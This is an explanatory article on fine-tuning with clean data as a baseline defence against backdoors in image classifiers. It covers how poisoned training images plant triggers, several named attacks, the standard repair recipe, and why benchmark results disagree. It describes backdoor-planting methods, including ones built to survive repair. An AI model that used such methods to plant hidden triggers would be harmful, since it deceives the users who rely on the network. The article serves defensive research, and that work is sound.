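# Fine-tuning on clean data as a baseline for removing neural-network backdoors

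## What a backdoor is and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image or a particular phrase in a text. On all other inputs the network works normally, so its users have little reason to suspect anything. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data or by controlling the training itself. The simplest way to remove one is to continue training the network on a small amount of data that contains no triggers. Researchers call this fine-tuning on clean data and use it as the baseline for judging more elaborate defences.

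### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including trucks, frogs and birds. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. An attacker can pick some training images at random, paste a 3×3 black-and-white pattern into a corner of each, change their labels to "bird" and put them back. The corner pattern is the trigger, and "bird" is the target label, the output the attacker wants for any image that carries the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that about 75 poisoned images among the 50,000 were enough for this kind of attack.

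The attack works through ordinary training. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's predictions fall from the labels. With poisoned data the total loss has two parts:

$$\sum_{\text{clean images}} L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned images}} L(f(\tilde{x}),\, \text{bird})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's prediction for an image $x$ with label $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ is an image with the trigger. A truck labelled "bird" adds a large loss as long as the network bases its prediction on the truck's shape. The relabelled trucks, frogs and ships have only the corner pattern in common, so the network can easily reduce the second sum by linking that pattern to "bird". The link adds almost nothing to the first sum, because ordinary photographs do not contain the pattern.

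Testing a network on images held back from training does not reveal a backdoor, because those images carry no trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted 90 different backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of digits with the trigger. They then built a street-sign detector with a yellow square as the trigger. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, yet it labelled about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It also labelled a real stop sign near their office as a speed-limit sign when they photographed it with a Post-it note stuck on it.

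### Measuring the attack

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that carries the trigger. If 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images have the corner pattern, the rate is 10%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines it this way, but *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones, which would give 5,000/45,000, or 11.1%. For attacks that poison a single class, the rate is sometimes given for that class alone, so 75 poisoned bird images could be reported as 1.5% of the bird images or 0.15% of the training set.

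Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without a trigger. A classifier that gets 9,182 of the 10,000 test images right has a clean accuracy of 91.82%.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. In symbols, with $T$ as the operation that adds the trigger,

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\right].$$

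To compute the ASR for the running example, a researcher sets aside the 1,000 birds in the test set, pastes the pattern into the other 9,000 images and counts how many the model classifies as "bird". If it classifies 8,441 that way, the ASR is 8,441/9,000, or 93.8%. These values are realistic. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports a clean accuracy of 91.82% and an ASR of 93.79% for a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor.

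The calculation leaves out birds because a network without a backdoor should still recognise a bird with a pattern in the corner. Including them would give such a network a score of about 10%. Even with birds left out, its score is seldom exactly zero, since any classifier mistakes a few frogs for birds.

Some early papers measured success differently. For its attacks on face recognition, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) includes an attack that makes the network assign traffic signs to any wrong class. Because that attack has no target label to count, its success rate is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean ones.

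### The attacks that recur in the experiments

Researchers often test defences against the same nine attacks. The attacks differ most visibly in the trigger, which can be a patch, a change to the whole image, or a pattern made separately for each input.

**Patches.** The running example uses BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, which adds a fixed patch to an image and changes its label. The Trojan attack, from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), starts from a trained model and needs none of its training data. The attacker computes a stamp that strongly excites a few chosen neurons inside the network, then retrains some layers to connect those neurons with the target label. The stamp can be a small square or a watermark over much of the image, so Trojan is not always a patch attack. The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues puts the patch only on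 images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right to a human inspector. Because a network can recognise ordinary images of that class without the patch, the attacker first distorts them slightly to make them hard to classify, which pushes the network to rely on the patch.

The Blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, uses a trigger that covers the whole image. It faintly mixes a second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the original. Each new pixel value is $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original pixel value, $k$ is the trigger's pixel value and $\alpha$ is the trigger's opacity. At $\alpha = 0.2$, an original value of 100 and a trigger value of 200 give 120.

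SIG, introduced in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images and, like the clean-label attack, leaves their labels unchanged. It needs more poisoned data than attacks that change labels. In the digit experiments, SIG weakened quickly once less than 20% of the target class carried the signal, whereas Barni, Kallas and Tondi say that attacks that change labels need 1–4%.

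Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that existing triggers leave abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and that a detector based on these changes caught 98.5% of triggered images. They then designed the low-frequency (LF) trigger, which is smooth and avoids these changes.

WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the image. When Nguyen and Tran (2021) asked people to tell altered images from originals, participants were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet and less than 8% of the time with each of four older triggers. WaNet applies the same warping field to every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image, so Dunnett and colleagues class the trigger as dynamic.

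**Input-specific triggers.** In the Input-Aware attack, a second network generates a new trigger pattern for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020) introduced it in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* and trained the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images. On CIFAR-10, the matching pattern activated the backdoor 99.3% of the time, and the classifier still gave the correct class for 88% of images with a mismatched pattern. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) presents SSBA, which uses steganography. An encoder network hides a string representing the target label in each image, as invisible noise that differs from one image to the next.

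According to Dunnett and colleagues, an attacker needs to control only the training data to use BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF or SSBA, but must control the training process to use Input-Aware or WaNet. The table gives the clean accuracy and ASR that Zhu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 before any repair.

| Attack | Trigger | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 91.82 | 93.79 |
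| Trojan | patch or watermark | 93.47 | 99.99 |
| Clean-label | patch | 84.55 | 99.93 |
| Blended | whole image | 93.44 | 97.71 |
| SIG | whole image | 84.49 | 97.87 |
| LF | whole image | 93.01 | 99.06 |
| WaNet | whole image | 92.80 | 98.90 |
| Input-Aware | input-specific | 94.03 | 98.35 |
| SSBA | input-specific | 92.88 | 97.07 |

The two attacks that keep the original labels leave clean accuracy seven to ten points lower than the others do. Heavy poisoning of the target class is a likely cause. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every training image of a class, the network could no longer recognise that class without the trigger, and each class in CIFAR-10 accounts for ten points of accuracy. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice the drop.

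### The defender's position

The defender in this research has received a trained network from someone else. Gu and colleagues described the two usual ways this happens. A customer either pays a cloud service to train a network or downloads one from a public collection and adapts it. Neither is unusual, and Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties.

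The defender can read and change all the network's weights. The defender also has a clean set, meaning trusted data without triggers, often 5% the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, or about 250 per class. But the defender has no triggered images and does not know the trigger, the target label, or even whether the network has a backdoor.

A defender can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR, which only researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can calculate. *Fine-Pruning* describes experiments that deleted the neurons least active on clean images. In three test networks, the backdoor collapsed after 68% to 82% of the neurons in one layer had been deleted. A real defender could not have seen that happen and would have had to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

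Training a new network from scratch would avoid the problem, but it is often impossible. People who publish models usually withhold the training data for privacy or copyright reasons, as Liu and colleagues noted when they designed the Trojan attack. A clean set of 2,500 images is a poor substitute for a training set of 50,000. Large networks can also take weeks to train on many processors, and many users turn to a third party to avoid that expense. If the defender does have the original data, it may include the images that the attacker poisoned.

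Repair is one of several kinds of defence. Detection methods try to determine whether a network contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to a given class, and flags the network if one class needs a far smaller patch than the others. A positive result gives the user reason to distrust the network but leaves the backdoor in place. Filtering removes suspicious examples from the training data, so only someone who has those data and controls the training can use it. Other methods inspect each input as it arrives and reject those that seem to carry a trigger.

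Repair, which much of the literature calls mitigation, changes the weights of a trained network. Guo and colleagues say it should keep accuracy on clean data about the same and bring the ASR close to zero. They also point out that a defender can repair a network without first establishing that it has a backdoor. Some attackers design backdoors to withstand further training.

### Gradient descent and the learning rate

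Fine-tuning changes the weights by the same method as the original training, stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer draws a small batch $B$ of images and calculates the loss $L$ on them. It also calculates the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Then it moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

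$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w L(w_t; B)$$

$w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move for a given gradient. If a weight is 0.50 and its gradient is 0.2, one step changes the weight to 0.498 with a learning rate of 0.01, or to 0.48 with a learning rate of 0.1. Training often starts with a high learning rate and lowers it later. Turner and colleagues started at 0.1, then lowered it to 0.01 after 40,000 steps and to 0.001 after 60,000.

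During a repair, every image in the batch comes from the clean set, so the update lowers only the clean loss, which is the loss on clean images with their true labels. The backdoor loss is the loss on triggered images with the target label, and it is low while the backdoor works. The update formula does not include it, and the defender has no triggered images to compute it from. If the backdoor disappears, that is a side effect of the path the weights take in fitting the clean images.

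## The fine-tuning procedure, from transfer learning to backdoor removal

Fine-tuning comes from transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a network trained for one task to another, reusing what it has learned, usually because they have too little data to train a new network from scratch. Defenders later adopted the procedure almost unchanged to remove backdoors while keeping the rest of what the network has learned.

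### Fine-tuning in transfer learning

Chollet (2020), in *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, works through a typical case for users of the programming library Keras. The starting point is Xception, a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The new task is to tell cats from dogs, with 9,305 training images. Chollet removes the last layer, which gives a score for each ImageNet class, and puts in a new layer with a single output. At first only the new layer's 2,049 weights change, while the other 20.9 million stay frozen at their old values. After two epochs, or passes through the training images, the network classifies 97% of held-out images correctly. Chollet then unfreezes the rest of the network and trains everything at a learning rate of 0.00001. (That rate is for Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the step for every weight,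 so it is not directly comparable with the rates in most backdoor experiments.)

Both the order of the steps and the low learning rate protect the network's existing features. A feature is a property of the image that some part of the network responds to, such as an edge or a patch of fur. The new layer starts with random weights, so its first errors are large. If Chollet trained the whole network from the start, those errors would produce large gradients in every layer and destroy the existing features. The low rate also guards against overfitting. A network with millions of weights can memorise a few thousand images and then do worse on new ones.

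Old features are worth protecting because many of them are useful for more than one task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured this by splitting ImageNet into two halves, A and B, with 500 classes each. They trained an eight-layer network on A, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on B. The first two layers worked about as well as layers trained on B itself. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and further with four or more. Part of the drop also appeared when they froze layers trained on B and retrained the layers above them on B, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and the upper ones could not relearn this adaptation alone. This loss disappeared when they let all the layers train.

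Yosinski and colleagues were also surprised to find that networks that began with layers from A and then trained fully on B were 1.6% more accurate, on average, than networks trained only on B. The advantage remained after 450,000 further training steps, and training networks on B alone for the same extra time did not produce it. They thought the most plausible explanation was that the effects of the first dataset persist through long retraining. This persistence is useful to engineers, but it suggests that a backdoor, which the network also learned from its first dataset, might survive fine-tuning.

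### Training all the layers or only the last

We can write the network as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, where $g_B(x)$ is the list of features that the lower layers compute with weights $B$, and $v$ holds the weights of the last layer. Linear probing freezes $B$ and changes only $v$, while full fine-tuning changes both.

Linear probing uses far fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning but is usually less accurate. Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, adapted six networks to a small set of texture photographs in 47 classes. For one network, linear probing trained 48,175 weights and needed 11 gigabytes of memory, while full fine-tuning trained 87.6 million weights and needed 72 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning was more accurate for all six networks. On a standard vision transformer, for example, it reached 75.3%, compared with 71.4%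 for linear probing. They also tried LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, formed by multiplying two narrow matrices. LoRA reached 77.0% on the same transformer and beat full fine-tuning on five of the six networks. For linear probing and full fine-tuning, they tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.3 and kept the best, so a small rate is a sensible default in transfer learning but not a fixed rule.

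Full fine-tuning has a weakness on images unlike the training data. In ten comparisons by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, it raised average accuracy on familiar kinds of images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar kinds, such as sketches, from 66% to 59%. They traced the effect to the way gradients depend on the training images. Suppose the feature layer is linear, so that the prediction is $v^\top B x$, and the loss is the squared error. The gradient for $B$ from one training image $x$ is then

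$$\nabla_B \left(v^\top B x - y\right)^2 = 2\left(v^\top B x - y\right) v\, x^\top .$$

A training step on $x$ therefore changes the features $Bu$ of another input $u$ in proportion to $x^\top u$, the overlap between the two inputs. If $u$ has no overlap with any training image, its features do not change.

By the same algebra, a trigger pattern that does not overlap with the clean set would produce the same features in this simplified network after any amount of fine-tuning. Only a change in the last layer could weaken its effect. Real networks are not linear, and real triggers do overlap with clean images, so the result illustrates the difficulty of removing a backdoor but does not prove that one survives fine-tuning.

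Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing before full fine-tuning. Once the last layer fits the data, the errors are small, so the features then change 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. A defender's network starts in a similar state. The classes are the same, so the defender keeps the old last layer, which already fits clean images well. The features will therefore probably change little, which is a drawback for the defender.

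Linear probing is an even weaker repair because it leaves the features unchanged, so standard fine-tuning as a defence means full fine-tuning. Some attacks, such as BadEncoder, rely on the features being left unchanged. BadEncoder trains a network's lower layers to give triggered images almost the same features as an image of the target class. Any new last layer that recognises the target image will then give triggered images the same label. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) note in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that most such attacks survive if the user trains only the new classifier. When they trained all the layers of a BadEncoder model, the ASR fell from 99.8% to 12.7% in one epoch.

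### How fine-tuning became a defence

One of the first tests was on a small classifier of handwritten digits. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) used the digit 4 in printed computer fonts as the trigger, rather than a patch. They trained the network on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed fours, and gave all the printed fours a label of the attacker's choice. They built ten networks, one for each possible label. On average, 99.2% of new printed fours activated the trojan.

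They then continued training each network on handwritten digits alone, reasoning that this might overwrite the weights that held the trojan. With 12,000 images, 20% of the original clean data, the activation rate fell to 5.9%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from about 98% to 96%. A network without a trojan lost about as much accuracy when retrained, so the loss came from the retraining. They suggested that accuracy fell because the smaller set did not represent handwritten digits well enough.

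The 5.9% differs slightly from the usual ASR because one of the ten networks had "4" as its target label. For that network, every correct reading of a printed four counted as an activation, which could add up to ten percentage points to the average. The experiment also used networks with a single hidden layer, and a clean set four times the size that later became usual. Around the same time, Chen and colleagues tried a limited form of retraining against their own attacks and judged it ineffective.

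A year later another group, Liu and colleagues in *Fine-Pruning*, explicitly adopted the method from transfer learning, citing Yosinski and colleagues. They defined fine-tuning by two differences from training from scratch: it starts from the existing weights instead of random ones, and it uses a smaller learning rate because the final weights should be fairly close to the starting weights. They also stressed its speed. Fine-tuning AlexNet, an image network, took them less than an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

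The experiments tested fine-tuning on three backdoored models. The first recognised faces, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify the wearer as someone else. The second recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it answer with the next digit up. The third was a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note as the trigger. The table gives the results for fine-tuning alone.

| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
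|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Speech | 77.0 | 43.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 85.7 |

Fine-tuning removed one backdoor completely, weakened another and left the third almost intact. Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in all three cases, so it could not be used to tell whether fine-tuning had worked. Liu and colleagues attributed the failures to neurons that respond to the trigger but stay inactive on clean images. They also tested attacks that force the backdoor into neurons that clean images do activate. Compared with the earlier attacks, fine-tuning did much better on traffic signs, where it cut the ASR from 89.9% to 41.9%, but slightly worse on speech, where it cut the ASR from 78% to 52%.

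The argument for a smaller learning rate is weaker in backdoor removal than in transfer learning. A small rate keeps the weights close to their starting values, which helps in transfer learning because those values are good, but a defender's starting weights come from an attacker who may have chosen them with fine-tuning in mind. Liu and colleagues described fine-tuning as ordinary training from a starting point that the attacker picks. They pointed out that a backdoor could survive if a nearby minimum of the clean loss still contained it, and they could not rule out such starting points. As a stronger but more demanding repair, they proposed adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since with enough noise the procedure becomes the same as training from scratch.

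### The standard recipe

Many later comparisons use the settings from *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). This defence first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean data, then trains the original network to match the copy's internal activity while also learning from the clean labels. The first stage, standard fine-tuning, is also one of the paper's baselines.

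1. Start from the backdoored network, keep its last layer and allow all the weights to change.
2. Take a clean set of the usual 5%, or 2,500 images.
3. Divide the clean set into batches of 64 images.
4. Alter the images in each batch at random: pad each image by 4 pixels and crop it back to its original size, flip it horizontally half of the time, and blank one square with a side of 9 pixels (Cutout).
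5. Compute the usual classification loss and update the weights by stochastic gradient descent, with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0001.
6. Use a learning rate of 0.1 for the first two epochs and divide it by 10 after every second epoch.
7. Stop after 10 epochs.

The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. The loss is 0.69 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.11 when $p = 0.9$.

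Momentum and weight decay modify the basic update from the previous section. In a common implementation, the computer keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients and moves the weights along that total:

$$m_{t+1} = 0.9\, m_t + \nabla_w L(w_t; B_t) + 0.0001\, w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, m_{t+1}.$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the total builds up to ten times a single gradient, because $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$. If it keeps changing direction, successive contributions largely cancel. The weight decay term $0.0001\,w_t$ pulls every weight slightly towards zero, which discourages the very large weights that often accompany overfitting.

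The number of epochs is less definite than it appears in the list. Li and colleagues give 10 epochs for their defence and for the copy it learns from. They trained the baseline with the same settings but "until convergence", meaning until the results stopped changing.

Other researchers soon reused parts of the recipe. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses the same crop, flip and 9-pixel Cutout for the defences it compares with its own. When it runs the method of Li and colleagues, it fine-tunes with 5% clean data for 10 epochs.

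### What crop, flip and Cutout do

The three alterations are forms of data augmentation, which produces new training images from old ones without changing their labels. They are normally used to limit overfitting, which matters more than usual with only 2,500 images. Li and colleagues warn that a network trained on a small clean set can fit that set and lose accuracy on other images.

**Random crop** shifts the image slightly. It adds a border of 4 blank pixels on every side, turning a 32×32 image into a 40×40 one, and then cuts out a 32×32 window at a random position. The window has 9 possible horizontal positions and 9 vertical ones, so each image has 81 versions, shifted by up to 4 pixels in each direction. All versions keep the same label, so the network learns not to depend on an object's exact position.

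**Horizontal flip** mirrors the image with probability one half. A mirrored frog is still a frog, so the flip doubles the number of versions to 162 without making any label wrong. It would be a poor choice for tasks where left and right matter, such as reading text.

**Cutout** blanks a randomly placed square of an image. DeVries and Taylor (2017) introduced it in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* to prepare networks for partly hidden objects and to make them use the whole image instead of a few telling details. They first blanked the parts that activated the network most strongly, often heads, legs or wheels, but found that random squares worked just as well. The square's centre can be any pixel, so part of the square may fall outside the image. This was important for accuracy, probably because training also requires some images that are mostly whole.

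A square with a side of 9 covers at most 81 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 8%. DeVries and Taylor found that a side of 16, which covers up to a quarter of the image, worked best for CIFAR-10 when they trained on the full dataset.

The Cutout experiments also show how much these alterations help in ordinary training. A standard 18-layer network had a test error of 10.6% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, 4.7% with crop and flip, and 4.0% with Cutout added. The researchers chose and measured these alterations for clean accuracy, without considering backdoors, though shifting an image or blanking out a square may also affect a trigger.

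### How small the learning rate is

The definition of fine-tuning in *Fine-Pruning* includes a smaller learning rate than in training from scratch. However, the widely copied baseline of Li and colleagues starts at 0.1, the same initial rate that DeVries and Taylor used to train networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights.

Adding up the learning rates over all the training steps shows how much this matters. Dividing 2,500 images into batches of 64 gives 39 full batches and one batch of 4, so an epoch has 40 steps and ten epochs have 400. The totals are as follows.

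| Epochs | Learning rate | Steps | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.1 | 80 | 8 |
| 3–4 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 5–6 | 0.001 | 80 | 0.08 |
| 7–8 | 0.0001 | 80 | 0.008 |
| 9–10 | 0.00001 | 80 | 0.0008 |
| All | | 400 | 8.8888 |

With a constant learning rate of 0.001, the sum over 400 steps would be only 0.4, or 22 times less.

The sum sets a limit on how far the weights can travel. In plain gradient descent each step moves them by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. If no gradient is longer than $G$, then

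$$\lVert w_{400} - w_0 \rVert \;\le\; G \sum_{t} \eta_t .$$

Momentum of 0.9 can raise the limit on how far the weights move by up to a factor of ten under either schedule. The weights normally move much less than the limit allows, because gradients from different batches partly cancel and become smaller as the loss falls. But the limit is far lower for a run at a learning rate of 0.001, so the schedule that starts at 0.1 might move the weights far enough to remove a backdoor when that run could not.

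The first two epochs account for 90% of the total, and the last four for about 0.1%, so most of the recipe's effect on a backdoor probably occurs in the first 80 steps. The uncertainty about the number of epochs is also less serious, because if the rate kept falling by a factor of ten every two epochs, any amount of further training would add less than 0.0001 to the total.

Weight decay is too weak in this fine-tuning run to reliably erase connections that only the trigger uses. When a weight receives no gradient from clean images, only weight decay changes it, and even with momentum, the weight shrinks by less than 1% over the whole run.

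The fine-tuning schedule is still short compared with ordinary training. DeVries and Taylor trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 128, and their learning rates, summed over all training steps, come to about 2,900. The same sum for the fine-tuning schedule is about 0.3% of that.

Other researchers use "fine-tuning" for quite different schedules. Sha and colleagues define conventional fine-tuning as training the whole model at the same learning rate as in the original training. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) trains its backdoored models at a learning rate of 0.1, then runs the fine-tuning stage of its proposed repair at 0.01 for 50 epochs. Two papers can therefore both report a fine-tuning result on the same attack while using schedules that let the weights change by very different amounts.

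## Benchmark comparisons on image classifiers and how far to trust them

Many papers that propose a new defence use standard fine-tuning as a baseline. Two of them, by Li and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, tested it on a wide range of attacks. In both, fine-tuning on 5% clean data lowered the average ASR from nearly 100% to just under 40%, but their results on individual attacks differ by as much as 64 percentage points.

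### Two comparisons with similar averages

Li and colleagues compared four defences on six attacks, five of them on CIFAR-10. They ran the sixth, Refool, which uses a faint reflection as its trigger, on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. Fine-tuning lowered the mean ASR from 99.0% to 37.4% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.9 points. Their own distillation method lowered the mean ASR to 7.2% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Mode connectivity repair, which trains a path of low-loss networks between two copies of the backdoored one and picks a network along it, lowered the mean ASR to 25.6%. Fine-pruning, which deletes the neurons least active on clean images before fine-tuning, lowered it only to 67.0%.

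On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues tested ten attack settings from BackdoorBench, an open-source collection of attacks and defences with shared default settings and a public leaderboard. Fine-tuning lowered the mean ASR from 95.7% to 38.8%, while mean clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.8%. Their own method, FT-SAM, is a form of fine-tuning that searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low clean loss. It reached a mean ASR of 2.5%.

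The table gives the ASR that remained after standard fine-tuning.

| Attack | Li and colleagues (%) | Zhu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.2 | 1.7 |
| Trojan | 71.8 | 35.5 |
| Blended | 36.6 | 82.2 |
| Clean-label | 75.1 | 10.8 |
| SIG | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Refool | 14.4 | – |
| BadNets, all classes | – | 1.2 |
| Input-Aware | – | 65.9 |
| LF | – | 93.9 |
| SSBA | – | 90.0 |
| WaNet | – | 1.3 |
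| **Mean of all attacks tested** | **37.4** | **38.8** |
| **Mean of the five shared attacks** | **42.0** | **27.2** |

In the "all classes" version of BadNets, the trigger moves every image to the class after its own instead of to a single target.

The overall means agree only by coincidence. On the five attacks that both studies tested, Li and colleagues' mean is 42.0% and Zhu and colleagues' is 27.2%. Li and colleagues' overall mean is lower than 42.0% because it includes Refool, which fine-tuning mostly removed. Zhu and colleagues' is higher than 27.2% because it includes LF, SSBA and Input-Aware, which fine-tuning mostly failed to remove. The mean is also a poor guide to the result of a single repair. In Zhu and colleagues' study, five of the ten settings ended below 11% and four above 65%, so only Trojan was near the mean.

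The studies also differ on which defences outperform fine-tuning. Fine-pruning did much worse than fine-tuning in the first study but better in the second, where its mean ASR was 21.7%. Against BadNets, it left an ASR of 99.7% in the first study and 0.8% in the second. Li and colleagues thought fine-pruning did poorly because the last convolutional layer of their network had too few neurons to separate those serving the backdoor from those used for ordinary classification. That layer has 64 channels, compared with 512 in the network of Zhu and colleagues. Distillation was clearly the best defence in the paper that introduced it, but it left a mean ASR of 23.7% in the later study.

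### Why the same attack gives different results

The two papers use the same name for the baseline and the same share of clean data, but little else matches.

| Setting | Li and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-16-1, a small residual network | PreAct-ResNet18, a much wider one |
| Mean clean accuracy before repair | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 every two epochs | 0.01 |
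| Length | 10 epochs, or until convergence | 100 epochs |
| Batch size | 64 | 256 |
| Augmentation | crop, flip and Cutout | BackdoorBench defaults |
| Blended trigger | random noise, opacity 0.2 | Hello Kitty picture, opacity 0.1 |
| Poisoning rate | 5–10%, depending on the attack | 10% |

The learning rates add up to similar totals over a whole run, even though the rates themselves are very different. With batches of 256, an epoch on 2,500 images has 10 steps, so 100 epochs have 1,000 steps. At a constant rate of 0.01, the rates add up to 10, compared with 8.9 for the ten-epoch schedule of Li and colleagues. The weights can therefore move about the same maximum distance under both schedules. Li and colleagues' schedule covers most of that distance in 80 large steps rather than 1,000 small ones, which may still matter.

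Neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement, because neither changed these settings one at a time. However, both include comparisons in which a single change had a large effect.

Changing the architecture can also change the result. Zhu and colleagues also ran their tests on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Against BadNets, fine-tuning left an ASR of 0.4% on PreAct-ResNet18 but 99.5% on VGG19, an older design without residual connections. Neither network is easier to repair in general, since VGG19 had the lower mean ASR after repair on CIFAR-10, 16.4% compared with 38.8%. Part of that gap arises because the LF backdoor had hardly taken hold in VGG19, with an ASR of 13.8% before any repair. Without LF, the means are 18.0% for VGG19 and 32.7% for PreAct-ResNet18.

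The results also depend on the dataset. After fine-tuning, the mean ASR over eight attack settings was 62.4% on GTSRB and 46.5% on CIFAR-10. For BadNets, it was 45.8% on GTSRB and 1.7% on CIFAR-10, although fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs on GTSRB and 100 on CIFAR-10. Input-Aware showed the opposite pattern on Tiny ImageNet, where fine-tuning reduced its ASR to 0.7%.

The position of the patch can decide whether fine-tuning works. Li and colleagues moved the BadNets patch from the corner to the centre of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 90.8%, compared with 17.2% for the corner patch. They suggested that clean images less easily overwrite what the network has learned about the centre. But when they dimmed the central patch to 80% of its brightness, fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 12.7%. The paper gives only one figure for each brightness, so some of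 the difference may be due to chance.

A few results were consistent across the settings that Zhu and colleagues tried. Fine-tuning brought WaNet's ASR below 3% in every combination of network and dataset described here. Blended and SSBA always kept an ASR above 55%, and LF kept at least 83% wherever the attack had worked before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did report a low ASR for Blended, but they used a different picture as the trigger.

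Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found the same kind of failure with repeated runs. They trained several networks for each attack in BackdoorBench, using different random seeds, and counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR fell to 5% or less. Across fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation, only 1 of 69 attempts removed a Blended, LF, Refool or FTrojanNN backdoor, while all 33 attempts on BadNets succeeded. A new defence can therefore look far better than fine-tuning, or hardly better at all, depending on which attacks its designers choose to test.

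### The size of the clean set

More clean data usually helps, but the effect is uneven. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that Zhu and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on clean sets of three sizes, with each size given as a share of the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Attack | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| WaNet | 9.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Input-Aware | 69.5 | 65.9 | 10.4 |
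| Blended | 88.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 |
| SSBA | 94.9 | 90.0 | 65.3 |
| LF | 98.9 | 93.9 | 69.2 |
| Trojan | 99.7 | 35.5 | 99.6 |
| **Mean of all ten settings** | **48.3** | **38.8** | **33.3** |

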